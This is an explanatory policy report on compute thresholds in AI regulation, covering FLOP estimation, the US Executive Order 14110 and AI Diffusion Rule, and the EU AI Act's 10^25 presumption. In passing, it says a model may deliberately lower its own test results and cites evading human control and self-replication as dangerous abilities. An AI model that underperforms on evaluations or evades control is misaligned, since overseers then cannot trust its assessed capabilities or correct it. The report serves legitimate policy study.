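# Writing compute-based AI rules into law in the European Union and the United States

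## Training compute and how laws use it

A compute threshold is a legal test that sorts artificial intelligence models by the amount of calculation used to train them. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft. The idea entered government policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required reports to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union followed in 2024 with the AI Act, a binding regulation that covers general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. President Donald Trump revoked the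 American order in January 2025. State legislatures and members of Congress have since taken up similar tests, usually at 10^26 operations, but Congress has passed no general statute on AI models.

### Measuring training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that most AI training uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, while an amount of compute is like the distance a car has travelled, a comparison made in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia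 A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. The same chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

Developers can estimate the total without counting operations one by one. The standard formula goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

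Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model processes. The factor of six comes from adding the operations in two steps. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter for each token.

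Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the usual American one. Its developer would have to meet the European Union's duties for systemic risk but would fall outside a law set at 10^26. A model of the same size would need nearly 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is close to this example, with 405 billion parameters trained using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

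The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters, so an estimate based on a model's advertised size can greatly overstate its compute.

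Providers may also estimate training compute from the hardware they used. The European Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. By this method, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second would take about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model above. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, which matters only for models near the threshold.

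Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. Fine-tuning, or later adjustment, usually added around 1 per cent, and many downstream developers repeat it on the same model. Under the AI Act, providers instead count cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples with a model and trains on the best ten, the Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs help to train the new one.

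These choices have become more important with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and then trains on the results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter per token, covering a forward pass to generate the attempts, another through a reference copy of the model, and a full training pass. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have both become more important relative to pre-training. Laws can therefore reach different totals for the same model depending on whether they count only pre-training or everything.

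### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers want to know whether a model is dangerous, which training compute indicates only indirectly. Researchers have observed that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models pose greater risks because people can misuse them in more ways and because more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler concede that every step in this reasoning is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they defend its use mainly on practical grounds.

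The strongest practical reason to base rules on training compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. By then, someone may have stolen the model or used it to do harm. But a company that is about to rent or occupy tens of thousands of chips for months has to budget for them and knows roughly how many operations it will buy, so a law can require it to secure the model while training is still under way.

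Compute can also be expressed as a single number that is comparable across different hardware and software. Tests of ability don't give such a number, because there are several competing benchmarks for the same skill, and small changes in how a tester words a question can change the score.

Advocates add that outsiders can check the figure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can tell how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming the compute that developers report. If a developer owns its data centres, there are no cloud provider's records to check its report against. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cites an earlier AI rule in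 New York to warn that many companies may conclude a law does not cover them if they are left to decide for themselves.

Finally, a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Regulating the AI Frontier*. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and a 10^26 run at about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. But the threshold exempts fewer firms as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^26 run would cost in about seven years what a 10^25 run costs today.

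### The threshold as a filter

Heim and Koessler conclude from these strengths and weaknesses that the weight of a legal duty should match the quality of the measure that triggers it. Compute is a crude measure but easy to apply, so it should trigger duties that are light or easy to reverse, such as notification, testing and risk assessment. Burdensome or lasting restrictions should wait for better evidence, especially the results of those tests. A regulator may require some precautions at the start, such as strong security, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model proves harmless. The Institute for Law and AI takes the same position, treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

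Other fields of law already use thresholds to decide what gets closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and studies the site closely only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination by a hiring tool or a breach of copyright causes harm regardless of the model's size.

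Heim and Koessler's main opponent at the time was the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds would soon be obsolete. They replied that a first filter does not need to be precise. This is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers lose some time and money on reports and tests, but much less so for dangerous models below it, which never reach the second stage.

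*Beyond Training* (2026), citing earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways developers can produce a capable model that falls below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and spending more compute when the model runs. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but by 2026 the link had become weak enough for very capable models to fall below the American threshold.

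Researchers still disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the literature into work that favours well-designed thresholds, work that rejects them, and work that would accept them only alongside measures that track risk more directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* fits the third group. It advises against using training compute alone and concludes that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive initial screen.

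### Other kinds of threshold

The California working group proposed three practical tests for any threshold: how early a developer can know the quantity, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The main alternatives to training compute do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

A **capability threshold** is based on what a model can do, such as find and exploit software flaws. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use this kind of threshold in their own safety policies. Capabilities are closer to the actual risk than compute is, but they can be measured only during or after training, when much of the money has been spent. Testers also struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer or the model itself may deliberately lower its test results. Heim and Koessler consider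 capabilities much harder to check from outside than compute, because the checker needs deep access to the model. The California working group, however, notes that outsiders can rerun an evaluation, whereas confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's machines.

A **developer-based threshold** is set by a company's revenue or AI spending, not by the compute used to train any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company cannot escape such a test by training a strong model more efficiently. The California working group cautioned against generic measures of company size because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build an influential model, and because a large firm in another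 industry might come under the law merely for experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending, unlike one of total revenue, avoids covering such a firm, but both tests miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

A **hardware-cluster threshold** applies to a group of connected chips and is measured in FLOP/s. It covers possession of computing capacity, whether the owner uses it to train models or only to run them. Executive Order 14110 had both a cluster threshold and a training threshold, and the two figures are easy to confuse. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists two that would prohibit clusters above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s.

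### The forms a rule can take

Any compute threshold set in law will become outdated as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law and AI cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that continued, a level of ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two and a half years later, a drop equal to the gap between the American and European thresholds. Lowering a threshold keeps models of the same ability in scope but also brings in start-ups and universities, while raising it exempts them along with more capable models. Some propose counting "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic progress, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it because there is no agreed way to measure it.

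Someone therefore needs the power to revise a threshold. Whether anyone has that power depends on the threshold's legal form, and so does how likely the threshold is to survive a change of government or corporate strategy.

| Form of rule | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | No regulator directly; sometimes courts or consumer-protection authorities | The company | At once |
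| US executive order | The president, through agencies using powers they already have | The president or a successor | At once |
| US agency rule | The agency, under the statute that empowers it | The agency through a new rule; Congress; the courts | Usually months or years |
| Statute or EU regulation | The authority that the law names | The legislature; the courts; for a US state law, also Congress | Often years |
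| EU delegated act | The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models | The Commission through a new act; EU legislators; the EU courts | Months |

The Institute for Law and AI suggests that a company's public safety commitment could help establish a duty of care in a negligence case, and that falsely claiming to follow one could breach advertising or consumer law. Both kinds of case need a claimant or an authority willing to sue, and neither stops a company from openly changing its policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, contends in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments within two years.

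An executive order directs the government and can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce update its threshold "as needed on a regular basis", which made the threshold unusually easy to adjust. Trump removed it just as easily by revoking the order with Executive Order 14148, and a second Trump order called for a review of the actions agencies had taken under Biden's.

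Agency rules last longer because they are harder to make. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and answers them before the rule binds anyone, and it must follow a similar process to repeal the rule. Congress can shorten the wait by authorising interim or direct final rules, which move the comment period to after publication. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, discusses two recent changes in how courts review agency decisions. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that set a compute threshold under an old, general statute would be open to legal challenge on both grounds.

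A statute gives the most protection against a change of mind in the executive, which is the main reason to codify a promise or an order. But a threshold written into a statute is harder to change, unless the legislature delegates the power to change it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act delegates that power to the Commission, which can amend the threshold by delegated act, a binding measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law without reopening the rest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, compares the AI Act with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, and points out that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

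## Two US federal rules made and revoked without Congress, 2023–2025

The first American compute rule grew out of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The commitments contained no compute figure. They covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models then available, so a company could not be sure before training whether a model would qualify.

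### From promises to a duty to report

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for large, general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

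Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both from attack. They also had to hand over the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This turned part of the July promises into a legal duty, but only to disclose. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, set no safety standard, and gave the government no power to stop a release.

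Under the definition alone, each company would have had to judge how dangerous its own model was. The order therefore included compute thresholds, which applied until Commerce set its own. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both types prevented developers from avoiding the requirement by training in a different number format. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

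The order also covered anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform, in theory, 10^20 operations per second. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips if they compute with 8-bit numbers, or 100,000 if they use the more precise 16-bit format. The networking condition excluded machines that shared a building but weren't connected well enough to train one model together.

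### Where 10^26 came from

Neither the order nor the rule that Commerce later proposed to implement it explains the choice of 10^26 operations. The threshold may have been meant to sit above the models of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a figure. By these estimates, the largest known models of 2023 took between a fifth and a half of the threshold, and no model is known to have exceeded it that year.

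Officials may have picked the first power of ten above existing models. That would match the July commitments, which also applied only to models beyond the current frontier, and would explain why the order could take effect without immediately burdening any product on the market. But this is an inference from the timing and the numbers, and the official documents do not confirm it.

The cost of a training run also shows how few companies the figure could affect. In early 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that 10^26 operations would take about 34.7 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly the $70 million that Heim and Koessler give. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed attempts, which gave about $104 million, and judged that very few American companies had spent that much on one run.

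By the same arithmetic, training a biological model at the 10^23 threshold would cost only about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The order's threshold for biology therefore did not automatically exempt small developers, an exemption that advocates usually cite as an advantage of compute thresholds.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to bind private companies. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to expand American industry for the Korean War, and presidents have mainly used it to put government orders ahead of other customers' and to pay for new factories. Biden used a less prominent provision that lets the president demand reports and records from "any person" where this helps to administer the Act. The provision expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

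The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence industries and runs export controls, set out the legal argument in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore had to know which companies were building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It also had to know about the models' dangerous abilities, because hostile states or terrorists might use them and the defence industry would have to prepare. The bureau used this last argument to bring tests for biological weapons and self-replication under a law about industrial supply.

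In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had exceeded his powers under the Act. On Mehra's reading, the power to collect information serves the Act's main purpose of making sure that goods and services are available for national defence. Earlier presidents had used the Act for weapons, minerals, energy and, during the pandemic, ventilators, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra added that, under the major questions doctrine, a court might find that Congress had not clearly authorised so significant a step.

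Mehra's argument is weak where it takes the purposes of the reporting duty largely from the order's opening statements about fraud, bias and the labelling of AI content. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Mehra is more persuasive in describing the reports as groundwork for future regulation, since the order demanded them "on an ongoing basis" rather than for a single industry study. Mehra also accepts that the Act's language on information is broad and that a narrower order aimed at specific foreign threats could be lawful.

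No court settled the matter before the order was revoked, but the statute Biden chose limited what he could do in any case. A power to collect information could support a reporting duty but not a general duty to make models safe, which would have needed a different legal basis, most obviously a new act of Congress.

### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce bureau sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would replace the survey with regular reports.

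Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it planned to start a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, and would keep the answers confidential. After reporting once, a company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new, unless it had something new to report, until it had made seven such confirmations in a row.

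The proposal also filled gaps in the order's definitions. It counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as training, along with the initial run. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. For clusters, the bureau raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by linking several sites. It also measured a cluster's speed without "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros in a calculation and lets chip makers advertise double the usual speed. It would therefore take about 50,000 H100 chips to reach the reporting threshold, instead of the 25,000 needed at advertised speeds. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

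The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. The bureau acknowledged in the Federal Register that the order's threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". At first, the government would therefore have learned mostly about plans and data centres, because there would have been few finished models to report.

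Some critics questioned the reliance on compute thresholds, including Omaar (2024), who wrote *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

Commerce appears never to have finalized the draft rule or formally withdrawn it. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so Commerce kept its general power to survey industry. But it no longer had a presidential instruction to use that power on AI developers, and the order that supplied the draft rule's definitions and thresholds was no longer in force.

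Although the order was in force for less than 15 months, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits it with showing that governments can administer compute-based reporting and that cloud companies can report on their customers. The first claim has some support, because Commerce did run a mandatory survey. But one survey, at a time when almost no model exceeded the threshold, is weak evidence that companies would have reported accurately year after year. The second claim goes further than the order, in which Biden only told Commerce to propose rules that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models.

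### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which used the same compute threshold for a stricter purpose. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and introduced one on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It relied on export-control law, under which a company may need a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The bureau issued it as an interim final rule, without waiting for public comments.

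Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how it sorted countries into tiers. Most of the world faced caps on imports of advanced chips, but a country or company could raise its cap by meeting security and reporting conditions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not receive the chips at all.

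The same rule placed the first American export restrictions on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took more than 10^26 operations. Crossing that threshold had required reporting to the government under Biden's order, but could require its permission under the Diffusion Rule. This worldwide licensing system seems to go further than Heim and Koessler had recommended, since they wanted compute alone to trigger only duties that are light or easy to reverse.

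Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* explains two large gaps in the control. First, it exempted open-weight models, since nobody can contain weights once they are published. Second, it did not address what foreign users did with closed models through ordinary accounts. The rule could stop a company from transferring its weights to a foreign data centre without a licence, but foreign customers usually use closed models over the internet while the weights stay on servers in the United States.

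Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the tiers and caps, and the rescission also covered the control on model weights.

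The announcement left the Diffusion Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of agency rules. Its weights control stayed there without effect for another 18 months. Commerce formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the department had never enforced it. The rule formally outlasted Biden's order, but a press announcement was enough to end its practical force because the agency that wrote the rule also decided whether to enforce it.

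### What survived

Parts of the Diffusion Rule are still law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that Commerce kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips. Both provisions concern hardware. The federal government lost its only compute threshold for models. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used other export powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies these as a power over emerging technologies and a power to tell an individual company that it needs a licence.

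Trump's own AI order of June 2026 also includes tasks similar to some in the revoked order, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation from developers.

Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, but Commerce proposed no other figure for general models before the order was revoked. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois then wrote 10^26 into their own laws.

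## How the European Union wrote a compute threshold into its AI Act

The European Union put its compute threshold into ordinary legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council had to agree on. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Biden's executive order, but its proposal had no compute threshold or separate duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators did not agree on either until late 2023, after three of the largest member states had opposed binding rules for such models.

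### From regulating uses to regulating models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A model built for no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes that the proposal did not precisely address foundation models, then the usual term for large models that other developers adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well into the negotiations, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

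A law based on uses also tended to put duties on the wrong company. A firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have had to document how the system worked and test it for errors, although only the model's developer had much of the information needed to do so. The developer would have had few duties as long as it did not market the model for a high-risk use.

The Council tried to close this gap in December 2022 by extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but it left the details to a later Commission measure. Parliament went further in June 2023 and placed duties directly on the developer of every foundation model. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database. Parliament's text had no compute threshold,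 so the same duties would have applied to GPT-4 and to a far smaller foundation model from a start-up.

By October 2023 negotiators were discussing tiers to reconcile the two positions. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper, describes the plan as common requirements for all foundation models and extra ones for "very capable foundation models" and for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google opposed using compute, training data or user numbers to define the tiers. It argued that more compute reliably produces a better model only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and that developers kept changing all three. Small models such as Mistral 7B already performed surprisingly well. Two models trained with equal compute could also differ greatly in safety if only one of the developers had checked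 its data and tested its model.

Google wanted regulators to judge finished models by testing their performance. But it conceded that such tests were "still very nascent" and proposed developing them through voluntary codes. Regulators therefore had no ready alternative to compute in late 2023. The final law makes capability the legal criterion and treats compute as evidence of it.

### Three governments against binding duties

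In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing statutory rules for foundation models, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. In a passage quoted by TechInformed, they argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Instead of statutory rules, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

Under the codes, developers would publish technical sheets covering their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Although the self-regulation was described as "mandatory", it would have had little force at first because developers that broke their codes would have faced no sanctions, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’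 for foundation models* (2023) reported.

France and Germany each had a prominent company to protect: Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies were building foundation models and had pressed for lighter rules. But a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter of 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it a historic failure.

France, Germany and Italy had considerable leverage because of the Council's voting rules. The Council adopts laws of this kind by qualified majority, and four member states with more than 35 per cent of the Union's population can block one. The three countries have about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

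The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked draft from 6 December, shows the terms the two sides were converging on. It kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but limited them mostly to documentation and copyright. Heavier duties applied only to models with systemic risk, and a provider could rely on a code of practice to show that it met them. The draft thus kept the codes that the three governments wanted, as a way of complying with a statute. It exempted open-source models from most duties unless they posed systemic risk, which helped companies such as Mistral that published their models' weights. It already contained the presumption at 10^25 operations, in almost the same words as the final law.

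Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes the result as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. According to the International Bar Association, the agreement remained uncertain until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament and the Council adopted it in the spring, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

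### Why the threshold is 10^25

No official document shows how negotiators arrived at 10^25. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, explains only why the Act uses compute. It says that people may not understand everything a model can do until after its release, and that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. The recital calls the threshold "initial" and says the Commission is expected to adjust it.

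The Commission has described the threshold's aim in general terms. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says the threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models". According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, officials said at a press conference after the December agreement that they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but they left companies to work out whether it covered them. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), an external study by Erben, Negele and colleagues published by the Commission's research centre, says only that the threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

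Negotiators may have chosen the highest power of ten that still included GPT-4. The models that existed in December 2023 fit this explanation. GPT-4 was trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute, while GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought only GPT-4 would automatically qualify, while the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) added Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others.

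Critics disagreed about whether the 10^25 threshold was too high or too low. Hacker called it too high because it covered so few models. Clark predicted in early 2024 that it would cover more companies than regulators expected, since many had already spent roughly $10 million, the cost of such a training run including failed attempts. Clark guessed that Mistral was one of them. The Commission's document put the cost at "tens of millions of Euros", and at that cost the threshold would have covered fewer developers.

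Hacker counted the models of 2023, while Clark considered what companies could already afford to train. Clark's prediction has been more accurate. Meta's largest Llama 3 model passed the threshold in 2024, and by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to do so within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### High-impact capabilities and the presumption

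Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act does not define systemic risk by compute, but the article's second paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations.

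Under the presumption, the Commission does not have to prove what a model can do before the model exists. But a provider below the threshold may still have the extra duties. If its model matches the most advanced ones in tests, the model meets the legal criterion regardless of compute, and the provider has to notify the Commission. A provider can judge fairly easily whether it has crossed the compute threshold, but Article 51 mentions "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any test or passing score, so the provider has much more room to argue that a smaller model does not qualify.

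The definition also changes as the technology advances, but the threshold does not adjust automatically. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations was close to the frontier in 2023. A similar model trained several years later may be far behind, yet the presumption still applies to it unless the provider rebuts it or the Commission raises the threshold by delegated act.

After the draft of 6 December, negotiators changed an "and" to an "or" in the definition of systemic risk. The draft required a risk to have both a significant impact on the market because of a model's reach and actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The final definition, which appears alongside Article 55, requires only one of these. A model with few users can therefore pose a systemic risk if its possible effects are serious enough, such as helping a small group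 build a biological weapon.

### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training compute is below 10^25. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to Recital 113, the Commission can also designate a model that already qualifies if the provider has failed to report it.

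Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the market, presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
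- the number of registered end-users

Unlike the compute threshold, the figure of 10,000 business users creates only a presumption about reach, which is one factor in an overall assessment. A popular model does not become a systemic-risk model just by passing that figure. This partly answers Google's objection that millions of people may use one model for trivial tasks while a few use another to do serious harm.

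Designation lets the EU cover dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, but it is slow because the Commission has to learn of each model, gather evidence and justify a separate decision. By then, the model may have been on the market for months.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The provider must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as new test results. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

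### From a training plan to a failed rebuttal

Suppose a company plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and sell access to it in the EU. Training takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 84 days on 10,000 H100 chips. On 1 March the company commits the chips and schedules training to start on 22 March.

Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the criterion. The company must therefore do so by 15 March, a week before training begins. It cannot wait until the model passes 10^25 operations, about 23 days into the run, around 14 April. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's preamble justifies the early date by the "considerable planning" that training takes, including the allocation of compute in advance.

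It is harder to say when a real company "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically become certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. A company that became certain only one week before could lawfully notify a week after training had started. Erben and colleagues also warn that such an early notice has limited value for assessing risk, because there is no trained model to examine. Its main use is to give the AI Office advance warning of the model.

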